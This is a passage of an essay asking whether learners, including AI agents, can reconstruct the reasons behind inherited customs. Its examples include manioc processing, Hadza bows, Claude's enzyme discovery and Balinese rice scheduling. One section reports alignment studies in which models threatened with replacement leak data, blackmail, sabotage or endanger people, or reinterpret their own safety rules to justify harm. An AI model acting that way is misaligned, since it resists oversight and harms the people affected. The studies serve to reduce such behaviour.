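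The wheel was never opaque to a physicist, who could have calculated a good setting without trying it, and this supports the learner-relative view. The inherited theories fit the view less well. The third premise suggests that a learner with more knowledge will find less hidden, but part of the problem became harder for these students to see after they received a correct but partial explanation. The imagined chemist who knew about niacin made the same kind of mistake. An agent that learns one good explanation may therefore get worse at noticing the effects it leaves out.

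Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the study, objected to drawing too strong a conclusion from it. He pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still some understanding. The students did not adjust the weights at random, and they avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in both respects.

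The students were new to their wheel, whereas the Hadza of northern Tanzania grow up with their bows. More than 95% of Hadza men own one, and boys start making their own as young as three, according to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). That article describes the study *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* (Harris, Boyd and Wood, 2021). Two of the researchers lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the string sat further from the inside of the bow. The study compared the answers with the results of engineering research.

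The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom instead of making the bow perform better. The researchers found no evidence that older men knew more than younger ones, or that a few experts knew much more than the rest, so decades of making and using bows apparently did not add to a man's causal knowledge. One possible reason is that a working hunter seldom changes one feature of his bow while keeping everything else the same, as an engineer would to learn what that feature contributes. If so, a trial-and-error learner could have a great deal of experience and still lack the data it needs.

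### Hoffman's reply to the manioc lesson

In *Reason isn't magic*, Ben Hoffman argues against the way people often tell Henrich's manioc story, as a warning against reasoning about traditions. The Africans who adopted manioc without the processing saved an enormous amount of work, and he asks whether anyone has weighed those hours against the illness. People today knowingly eat convenience foods that probably shorten their lives. He also asks how many Africans escaped starvation because manioc would grow where other crops failed.

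People could have grown manioc and still processed it, so the only benefit of dropping the steps was the labour they saved. The question about starvation instead compares having manioc with not having it. The labour saved could still be a lot, since processing took up a quarter of a woman's day. But it is harder to call this a trade-off if the people making it didn't know about the health risk, whereas someone who eats convenience food has at least heard that it is unhealthy.

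Hoffman also thinks the story unfairly compares a short spell of thinking by people who were trying to get by with hundreds of years of trial and error. A day's reasoning might show which steps make the root palatable, but he doubts that someone making a concerted effort to improve their life through reason would stop there. However, Henrich's imaginary mother would have kept investigating only if she had suspected a slow poison, and nothing she could observe suggested one.

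His best point is that people choose the manioc story because it is a case in which reasoning has trouble noticing the harm it does. Even a perfect reasoner will sometimes make a change that has a positive expected benefit but turns out badly. Tradition also gets things wrong, and a fair comparison would count the deaths that reasoning has prevented. If an agent questioned a hundred customs and improved its users' lives in ninety-nine cases, one disaster would not show that it should have left all the customs alone.

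Hoffman is right that one case can't discredit reasoning about traditions. But a high success rate isn't enough to vindicate it without some estimate of how much harm the failures do, because one large enough disaster might outweigh the successes.

### Hare's archangel and the cost of search

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a reasoner he called the archangel, which has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses such as a bias in its own favour. It needs no inherited rules, because in a new situation it can survey the consequences of every available action and pick the best one. Hare's opposite extreme was the "prole", who can't reason this way at all and has to get good principles from other people. He thought that everyone is partly like each of them. In his view, people do best to follow well-chosen principles in ordinary life, because they lack time and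 information and are good at deceiving themselves. They should reason like archangels mainly when choosing which principles to follow or teach.

No norm would be opaque to the archangel, except possibly norms that depend on minds as complex as its own, if Friedrich Hayek was right about the limits of what a mind can explain. But the archangel needs no time or effort to acquire knowledge or to think, while any real agent needs both.

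Rudolf Laine, who has written about AI and wisdom, uses machine learning's distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. In direct optimisation, an agent searches for a good answer when it needs one, as a chess player does when working through possible moves. In amortised optimisation, the agent looks up or reproduces the stored result of an earlier search. A custom that developed over centuries is a stored result, and so is much of what a language model knows. Laine takes the rumoured figure of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and about 5 × 10¹⁴ for producing one token, which is a word or part of a word. On these figures, training would have used as much computation as producing 20 billion tokens. Newer models do more searching while they answer, but they still start from a huge stock of stored results.

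Redoing a search can take a very long time. Alexander's review quotes Henrich on the people of Tierra del Fuego, who make an arrow in fourteen steps, using seven tools and six materials. Henrich asks whether the polishing skin really has to come from a fox, and whether the clay has to be white. Suppose each step has one alternative. If the steps don't affect one another, a craftsman can test them separately in fourteen trials. If they do, he has to consider 2¹⁴ combinations, or 16,384 arrows, which would take about 45 years at one arrow a day. An agent that knows how wood, glue and feathers behave can rule out most of these combinations without making them. Laine observes that successful search programs work like this. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, searched through future moves, but it used neural networks, which stored the results of earlier training, to select the moves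 to examine. So an agent that tries to do without one inherited rule will usually rely on a great deal of other inherited knowledge.

Whether the search is worth redoing also depends on how often the agent will use the result. Suppose that the search costs *c* and suggests a new rule, which the agent will use *n* times. If the new rule is right, it saves *g* each time. If it is wrong, which has probability *p*, it costs *h* each time. The search is worthwhile if

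n[(1 − p)g − ph] > c.

An AI system with millions of users can spread the effort of a search over an enormous number of uses, which the Tukanoan mother could not do, so *c* will hardly matter to it. But any mistake is repeated across those uses too. However large *n* is, the new rule does more good than harm on average only if *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *h*). If a wrong rule does fifty times as much harm per use as a right one does good, the agent has to be about 98% sure that its rule is right. More computing power lowers *p* only where the agent's knowledge and data can settle the question.

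An agent loses less from a mistake if it can spot the mistake and go back to the old rule, so redoing the search makes most sense where harm shows up quickly and people can reverse it, as when a cook tries a new spice. It also makes sense where the old rule solves a problem that people no longer have. The Scholar's Stage points out that family life and work in modern societies change greatly within two or three generations, so customs that suited the grandparents may not suit the grandchildren, and new ones have no time to develop.

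### Anthropic's enzyme claim

This argument assumes that capable AI agents can discover things that people have missed. On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic claimed that its model Claude had done so in biology. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. They first noticed it as an odd repeated sequence in bacterial DNA.

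According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* adds that they narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a string of short DNA repeats next to the genes for a known enzyme and a mystery protein. Human scientists then made the system in a laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short pieces of RNA. Anthropic named the system ART.

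The claim is narrower than some of the headlines. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the features around it. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

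A few days later, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen questioned how independent the discovery was. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he said the new finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Cumhuriyet's Turkish account of the same report, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, names him as Mestre. His team had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. He worried that the company might have trained later versions of Claude on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users'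 input, and that its biology team had no access to such records.

Mestre raised the possibility that his data was used, and Anthropic's denial is specific. The matching result does not show which of them is right, because two groups can independently find the same thing if it is real. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, Claude was closer to repeating an explanation than to proposing one, and the episode is much weaker evidence of what AI agents can discover alone.

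The third premise is reasonably well supported either way. The repeats were in the sequence data, but most biologists overlooked them. A team of specialists noticed them after long study, and according to Anthropic, a large group of agents noticed them within a day. But the evidence was already in a database, an advantage the agents would lack with most norms. No comparable archive records which villages dropped which customs and what happened to those villages afterwards.

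Claude's report also falls short of what reconstructing a norm's rationale requires. Anthropic does not yet know what the ART system does. Claude picked out a pattern that looked too orderly to be an accident, and people then had to begin experiments to find its function. An agent that picked out a custom in the same way would know that it was worth investigating, but not yet what would happen to people who gave it up.

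## What models gain from reading explanations

Most people who know why a custom is useful read the reason somewhere rather than discovering it themselves, and a language model has read far more than they have. Its training text is likely to include Henrich's account of manioc, the toxicology of cyanide and the history of pellagra, so it can explain preparation steps that the cooks who followed them could not. Someone who holds that opacity is relative to the learner might conclude that a model that has read these explanations no longer faces any opaque norms.

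This seems right for manioc, but it holds for other norms only if somebody has correctly worked out the reason and written it down.

### Gaps in the written record

People tend to explain norms after something has gone wrong, as they did when pellagra spread among people who ate untreated maize. Explanations are therefore likely to be scarcest for norms that every community has kept, and an agent that dropped one of those norms would have no earlier case to show what happens without it.

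Anthropologists have mostly not filled this gap. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a discipline that has largely committed itself to interpreting cultures instead of explaining them, and that resists comparison and generalisation. An ethnographer of this kind may record at length what a ritual means to its participants without counting how many of them fell ill. Evidence for comparing cultures exists, but it is spread across hundreds of thousands of pages of prose.

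Some reasons stay out of print because the norm would stop working if people knew them. *Never eat a Pigeon with a Pumpkin* (2024), a paper on how unsupported beliefs about food take hold, mentions the M&M trick, which the rock band Van Halen made famous. The band's contract required a bowl of M&M's backstage with no brown ones. If the band found a brown one, they knew the promoter had not read the contract carefully and might have skipped the technical requirements too. The trick depends on promoters mistaking the rule for a whim or a superstition. The band's singer eventually published the reason, but a model trained only on earlier text could not have read it.

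The record also covers some societies better than others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' answers with survey results and finds that the models make societies look more alike than they are. For 16 societies, asking the questions in a local language instead of English removed 69% of the shortfall in variation for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a model can hold knowledge about a society that an English question does not bring out. The missing variation matters because differences between places are often the best clue to what a norm does, as they were with maize in Mexico and Europe.

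A model that has read a false explanation may be worse off than one that has read nothing. *Never eat a Pigeon with a Pumpkin* lists purposes that scholars have proposed for food taboos, such as protecting a scarce resource, letting one group monopolise it, expressing empathy or strengthening a group's identity. With so many purposes to choose from, a writer can find one for almost any taboo, including those that only do harm. For example, people who class boiled water as a "hot" food avoid giving it to patients with a fever, which harms the patients. A writer looking for hidden wisdom could easily claim that this rule strengthens the group's identity.

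Repetition makes this worse, because a model trained to predict text becomes more likely to give Moore's theory of the Naskapi ritual each time the theory appears in its training data, even though a retelling adds no evidence. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, raises a similar worry about asking language models which variables cause which, since their answers may rest on associations in text or invented mechanisms instead of data. The paper proposes letting AI agents inspect data, find background information and explain a method's assumptions, but not supply the causal conclusion.

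A model could try to bypass other people's explanations by reading the original ethnographies. Goodall and colleagues tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures, for which an expert had recorded 115 features, such as the ritual's purpose and what people did during it. Scores could range from 0 to 1, rising when a model found features that were present and falling when it claimed features that were not. Average scores ran from 0.12 to 0.41. The best models scored above 0.60 on features that ethnographers usually state outright, such as whether the ritual was a funeral or involved dancing, but scores fell below 0.30 on features that a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort.

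The task is hard for people too. Two human coders agreed only moderately on the six features they both recorded. But the humans' errors were mostly missed features, whereas most of the models erred by reporting features that were not there, which is a serious problem when the goal is to find hidden functions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read better, but even a perfect reader could not recover an illness that the ethnographer never recorded.

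### Two values from the same cheeses

It is hard to tell how much explanations of human customs help a model, because nobody knows exactly which explanations it read or how often. AI developers can run a cleaner experiment on their own norms. Many of them write a model spec, also called a constitution, which is a document stating how their model should behave and sometimes why. They can control whether a model reads the reasons.

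In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage after pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour. In this stage, the model learns to predict a large, varied set of artificial documents that discuss the spec. The researchers worried that examples alone leave open which principle the model should learn from them.

In one experiment, researchers gave two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy read documents based on a spec that explained the preferences by the value of affordable and accessible things. The other read documents that explained them by attachment to American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed these preferences. When asked about subjects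 other than cheese, the copy with the affordability spec consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy with the American spec endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Copies that read the documents but never saw the cheese conversations showed the new values less strongly. So the conversations mattered too, although the cheeses in them were the same for both copies and could not have determined which value either one adopted.

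As with the household that eats no pork, an observer who saw only which cheeses the models chose could not tell which value lay behind the choices, and neither could a model that learned only from them. The values lead to different choices when circumstances change, which is when an agent deciding whether to keep a norm needs the right rationale.

The experiment also shows that the truth of a reason matters little to this kind of learning. The researchers had chosen cheese preferences that fitted both values, so neither value was the correct explanation, and the models adopted whichever one they had read about. Presumably, a model that read only Moore's account of the Naskapi would adopt that too, and might advise hunters to randomise even where the animals ignore them.

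Asking a model for its reasons would not necessarily expose the mistake. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained to prefer certain cheeses and American products, but with different motivations. When asked to explain a choice, the model that had learned the preferences as rules assigned by its constitution cited the constitution. The model that had learned them as serving America cited benefits to America, such as jobs. The model trained on bare rules mostly gave other reasons, such as that a cheese melts well, though after further training it began to cite benefits to America when it chose American products. These explanations reveal something about how each model was trained, but they are not independent evidence that the preferences are good.

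### Reasons compared with more rules

Preferring cheaper art is very different from keeping a norm that matters, so Chloe Li and colleagues also tested their method on agentic misalignment, in which a model that can take actions does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent and reads messages indicating that the company may replace it. It can then try to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

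The spec for this experiment explained why the model should accept its replacement. It described how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were conversations with one question and one answer, unlike the email test.

| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
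|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Reading about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Reading the documents had a large effect on Qwen2.5-32B and a smaller one on Qwen3-32B, where the rival method already worked fairly well. Combining the reading with fine-tuning worked much better than either did alone.

The advantage shrank as the researchers raised the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the reading fixed at 41 million tokens. With the reading, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data, and Qwen3-32B needed 60 or 10 times less, depending on whether the examples included written-out reasoning. But with 80,000 examples, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misaligned actions close to zero.

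When both methods score nearly perfectly, any remaining difference between them would only show up on a harder test. Reading explanations may also just be a more efficient way to learn what thousands of worked examples would teach. But the worked examples contained reasoning too, so the fact that training on them caught up does not show that a model can do without reasons if it sees enough good behaviour.

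Another experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues tested the effect of reasons more directly, using three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required, without explaining them. The second added the values and motivations behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules, making it about as long as the version with reasons. All the models received the same amount of training text.

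Reasons and subrules both reduced misaligned actions compared with the bare rules. The two differed most clearly in their effect on policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

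A reason may help because it excludes every reading that would defeat the rule's purpose, while a subrule excludes only one. For example, a confidentiality rule is harder to interpret as permission to hide a leak from the company's customers if its stated purpose is to protect them. But the difference on Qwen3-32B is only two percentage points, and subrules without reasons produced much of the improvement. That result gives some support to the view that detailed traditions can be worth following without an explanation.

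### What the reasons in *Teaching Claude Why* added

Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model took harmful actions in 22% of the tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant had very similar chances to do harm and never took them, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

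The researchers then produced better answers by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training the model on the answers. The assistant in these answers again resisted every temptation, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%.

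Another set of training conversations did as well with only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set built around temptations. In these conversations, the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get round some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. A model trained on these conversations also behaved better when it had something to gain itself. It did better on a broader check for bad behaviour too, so it had learned more than how to pass the temptation tests.

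To find out which part of their procedure mattered, Kutasov and colleagues left out one step at a time. In the last step, Claude compared each piece of advice with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the advice to fit better. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, close to the starting rate. When they instead left out the step in which Claude improved the user's question, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error.

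The researchers conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their evidence is consistent with this, but a rewrite changes the advice itself as well as the reasons given for it. The extra instructions also encouraged respect for rules and human authority. The model may have learned better attitudes along with better arguments, and the experiments don't show how much each contributed. The researchers list the lack of a full explanation for their results as a limitation.

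Another concern is that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it, so that it could recite the document perfectly and then ignore it. A test of this compared experimental models trained on documents about the constitution. Models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. This is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if the models had all been trained on the same amount of text, because more training could improve memory and behaviour separately.

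Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model, gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked what "you" think. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has not fully identified with the character described in the constitution. A pupil who knows what the catechism says but answers differently when asked for his own view has also learned the reasons incompletely. A model can also break a rule it knows well when it has something to gain.

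Together, these studies are good evidence that supplied reasons change what models do in situations the training never mentioned. That is a higher grade of reconstruction than repeating an explanation. But Anthropic wrote both its constitution and the reasons in it, and the researchers did the same for the cheeses. None of the models had to find a true rationale that nobody had given it, as an agent would with an unexplained custom.

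### Learning a norm from other people's reactions

Newcomers to an unfamiliar norm usually aren't told the rule clearly, let alone the reason for it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could learn such norms by living among agents that enforce them. A model controls a newcomer that joins five to nine other agents in a simulated place, such as a café, and has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. The community has one hidden norm from a library of 50, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or queuing in a zigzag. A newcomer that breaks the norm loses points, and a red cross appears over it for everyone to see.

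The newcomer has 200 steps to watch the others, act, and revise a written statement of what it believes the norm is. The researchers then freeze that belief and test it in new episodes. A model succeeds in an episode only if it completes its whole task without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in a familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
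| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% |

Being told the norms raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by nearly 47 percentage points, and it could then follow most of them well. People can evidently learn the norms by watching, since the best human attempts at each one averaged 88%, although that figure overstates typical human performance because it leaves out worse attempts.

The models learned mainly from breaking the norm themselves. Their beliefs improved less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol said it believed that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents came within that distance 173 times without being punished, each time giving the model evidence against its belief, but it revised the belief only when it was punished itself.

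The design of the test may explain part of this. The models kept a permanent record of the violations they had seen but could look back over only the last ten steps of ordinary behaviour, so they could not see most of the 173 moves at any one time. Still, a single unpunished move refutes a strict prohibition, and ten steps would often have contained several. By the standard set out earlier, the model had proposed an explanation but failed to rule it out.

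This weakness would be serious in the manioc kitchen, where most of the available information about the norm comes from the neighbours' behaviour and scolding. Real scolding is also harder to interpret than a red cross. *Reading the Room* (2026), another study of how language models learn norms, notes that sanctions often don't show which rule somebody broke.

Binze Li and colleagues also trained a small model directly to infer a norm from an interaction, choose permitted actions and judge other agents' behaviour. On norms it had not seen in training, success rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. Larger models might respond better to the same training.

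NormGym tests whether models can find out what a norm is, a step that comes before finding its rationale. Its norms have no rationale to find, because the researchers made them arbitrary ("silly rules," as the field calls them) so that a model could not succeed by remembering a familiar custom. An agent must be able to state accurately what a community expects before it can predict what would happen if the community stopped expecting it.

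### Do large models only pass on culture?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents. They compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises a vast number of facts about production without understanding any of them. In their view, a language model similarly summarises and reorganises what people have written but has no conception of truth and falsity.

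In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk for a workshop on AI and culture, Shalizi (2026) calls generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". On this view, an explanation of manioc reaches the model just as the recipe does, as something people have handed down. Someone who asks a model to justify a tradition is consulting another tradition, whose members include toxicologists but also the many writers who retold Moore. Farrell and colleagues also expect such models to be least accurate about situations that are rare in their training data. Obscure customs are among those situations.

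*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that language models have absorbed the patterns people use when they reason towards an explanation, so they can produce text that has the form of an explanation whether or not it is correct. People also produce elegant false explanations, but they can then experiment and argue about the results. A model does this only if someone gives it tools or oversight.

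The cheese experiment fits this view well. Two models each read a different account of the same preferences, and each passed on the account it had read. Each also applied its account to art and transport, which a library catalogue can't do, but Farrell and colleagues already accept that models reorganise culture in new ways.

NormGym is harder to reconcile with the view that models only transmit. Claude Opus 5 had no text stating which door the agents in a simulated café must use, yet it inferred enough about the hidden norms to succeed in more than half of the test episodes. In layouts it had never seen, it still succeeded 51.3% of the time. NormGym also tested for copying by giving all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm in this test, which used eight norms it had already solved perfectly.

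Farrell and colleagues write that an artificial system could in principle find things out, since human brains do, though in March 2025 they considered existing systems very far from doing so. They were mainly criticizing the large models themselves, rather than agents built from them that can act and observe the results. Such an agent can clearly form a hypothesis and revise it, but it does so from evidence it can observe within 200 steps, and its knowledge of why human customs exist still comes mainly from text.

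*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) leaves open whether language models will preserve present norms and biases or combine what they have inherited into something new. They could preserve them by reproducing them worldwide and shaping the text that trains later models. That would be a problem for an agent deciding whether to keep a custom, because if models repeat a false rationale in enough new text, later models will encounter it more often and it will look better supported than it is.

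### The lack of a direct test

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether models can explain unfamiliar customs. In such a test, researchers would describe a custom whose function the model has not read about, ask the model what the custom does, and compare the answer with the custom's measured effects. Existing benchmarks mostly test whether a model can identify what people in some culture consider acceptable.

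*CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2025) is probably the closest test, since it requires models to justify their judgements about social situations. In one part, ten models read short stories set in 75 countries, decided whether the behaviour in them was acceptable, and explained why. Another model graded how fully each explanation captured the relevant cultural rule. The average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 out of 1, so the explanations often left out important parts of the rule.

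But that grade compares the explanation with the rule itself. A model could get full marks for saying that guests in some country should accept tea, without knowing what would happen if they stopped. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) gets closer to obscure customs, because its questions cover superstitions and taboos such as whistling or sweeping at night. It reports a gap between models' factual and conceptual knowledge of Persian culture, but a model could understand what a taboo means to Persians without knowing whether following it has any effect.

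In *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, Syme, Motos and Placek (2026) used GPT-4 to look for evidence about ritual fasting, including its functions, in ethnographies of 56 societies. The researchers took their categories from evolutionary theories that fasting displays commitment, involves trade-offs with health or suits the local environment. They supplied these theories, and the model only identified passages that matched them.

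An easy partial test would check whether models explain customs that do not exist. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) does something similar with Persian idioms. It used GPT-4o to invent sayings that placed well-known Persian figures in events that never happened, then tested whether models could distinguish them from real ones. Someone could likewise invent a fishing taboo, attribute it to a real island and ask a model for its purpose. If the model confidently described how the taboo protects the reef, its explanations of real taboos would deserve less trust.

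A full test would need real customs with known effects. Suppose researchers measured the effects of 40 little-known customs, found a benefit in 20 and none in the rest, and kept the results unpublished until the models had answered. A model that called every custom beneficial would be right about 20 of the 40, no better than chance. To do well, it would have to identify the customs with no benefit and predict who would be harmed if people dropped the others. Measuring the effects would be the expensive part, as the figures for the Fijian fish taboo suggest.

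## Simulating what happens when a norm is dropped

When everybody keeps a custom, the only direct way to measure its effects is to have some people stop. But a researcher who knows how the parts of a system affect one another can simulate the system without the norm and see what follows. An anthropologist and an ecologist did this for a religious custom on the rice terraces of Bali, without putting any harvests at risk. Their work is among the best evidence that a learner can reconstruct a rationale that experts had missed.

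### Water temples and planting dates

Balinese farmers grow rice in flooded terraces on the slopes of volcanoes. Low dams called weirs divert river water into canals, and farmers who share a water source belong to an association called a subak. A network of shrines and temples to agricultural deities and the Goddess of the Lake stands alongside the canals.

*Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes two neighbouring groups of terraces on the Petanu river. One weir waters a hundred hectares belonging to a single subak, which has its own shrine and temple. A few kilometres downstream, another weir waters 350 hectares belonging to ten subaks. These have a shrine at the weir, two temples for the two main blocks of terraces, and a larger temple for the whole system. Once a year, representatives of the ten subaks meet at the larger temple and agree on a planting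 schedule. The farmers make this decision, although priests perform the rituals. A subak punishes members who ignore its decisions, so the schedule is also a norm.

The schedule has to balance sharing water against controlling pests. Rice needs the most water at the start of a planting cycle, when the dry fields have to soak, so if everyone plants at once there is not enough water. But if neighbours plant at different times, insects, rats and diseases can move from a harvested field to one where rice is still growing. When all the fields in a large area lie fallow together, the pests lose their food and their numbers collapse. Lansing and Miller cite field data in which pest losses were around 1% with synchronised harvests and 50% or more with continual cropping.

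They reduce the problem to a game between two farmers, one upstream of the other, who can each plant on one of two dates. If the farmers choose the same date, the downstream farmer loses a fraction δ of his crop for lack of water. If they choose different dates, each loses a fraction ρ to pests.

| | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date | 1 | 1 − δ | 2 − δ |
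| Different dates | 1 − ρ | 1 − ρ | 2 − 2ρ |

The upstream farmer always prefers the same date, but the downstream farmer prefers it only if ρ is greater than δ. Suppose δ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.3. The downstream farmer does better on a different date, harvesting 0.7 instead of 0.6, although the total is then 1.4 instead of 1.6. If the pests got worse and ρ rose to 0.5, both farmers would want the same date and the total would rise to 1.6. Worse pests can therefore increase the total harvest, though the downstream farmer gets less than before. Even with ρ at 0.3, the upstream farmer could get him to cooperate by giving up some water. If they split the loss, each would harvest 0.8, which is better for both than planting on different dates.

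Even when both farmers want to plant at the same time, they still have to agree on which of the two dates to use, and either will do. A temple meeting can choose the date without any power to punish, because neither farmer gains by planting on the other one.

Lansing and Miller asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were the worse problem. Where one subak got most of its water from another, farmers in the upstream subak worried much more about pests and farmers in the downstream one about water, as the game predicts. Recordings of meetings between subak heads also fit the game's predictions, since subaks synchronised their planting more in years of heavy pest damage and less in years of light rain. The farmers apparently understood the trade-off well. But the survey dates from 1998, after a disaster had taught everyone about pests, so it can't show how well farmers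 understood the trade-off before the disaster.

### The Green Revolution in Bali

The Green Revolution was the international campaign to raise harvests with new crop varieties, fertiliser and pesticides. As part of this campaign, and on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the government required Balinese farmers in the early 1970s to plant high-yielding rice two or three times a year. Each farmer planted as often as possible. The temples kept their rituals but lost control of the planting schedule. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali.

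Harvests rose at first. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) says that within two years, agricultural workers were reporting chaos in water distribution and explosions of pests. The authorities responded with pest-resistant varieties. One variety resisted the brown planthopper but was vulnerable to the tungro virus, and the next resisted tungro but was vulnerable to another disease. Some areas lost almost their whole crop, and output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985. Farmers remember the period as "poso", a time of hunger and failed harvests.

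Some farmers asked to go back to the old system. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, a university teaching case by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, reports that experts at the Bali Irrigation Project attributed these requests to religious conservatism or resistance to change. Official documents had mentioned the temples only as a "rice cult". Harvests began to recover when farmers resumed synchronised planting of their own accord, and the development bank's final evaluation accepted this.

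The collapse is strong evidence that something in the old system mattered, but the policy had changed many things at once. Lansing accepts that the new varieties were more vulnerable to pests and that the pesticides also killed the insects that eat pests. The recovery is more specific evidence because it followed the return of the schedule, though farmers may have changed other things at the same time. In a simulation, researchers can change only the schedule.

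### Lansing and Kremer's model

The anthropologist Stephen Lansing began studying the temples' part in irrigation in 1983. According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, he told development officials that the rituals were a successful system of ecological management, but they carried on with their plan. From 1987 he worked with the ecologist James Kremer on a computer model of two river valleys, which they published in 1993. Janssen and Anderies (2006), in *Stylized Models to Analyze Robustness of Irrigation Systems*, later rebuilt the model and described how it works:

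1. The units are 172 subaks along the Oos and Petanu rivers. Twelve dams supply them, and each subak has up to four neighbours. The model advances one month at a time.
2. Rain and groundwater feed the rivers. If the subaks at a dam ask for more water than it has, they all take the same cut.
3. Lack of water reduces the harvest. If a rice variety takes three months to grow and gets 100%, 90% and 50% of the water it needs, it yields the average, 80% of its potential.
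4. Pests multiply in each subak and spread from places with many pests to neighbouring places with fewer, reducing the harvest further.
5. At the end of each year, every subak compares its harvest with its neighbours' harvests. If a neighbour did better, the subak copies the schedule of the most successful one.

Lansing and Kremer first compared planting schedules coordinated at different scales, with no copying between subaks. When each subak planted independently, the average yield was 4.9 tonnes a hectare, because pests could always find a growing crop nearby. When the entire watershed planted together, pests were under control but water ran short. Groups of subaks about the size of a temple's congregation did best, because fields within a group lay fallow together and different groups needed water at different times.

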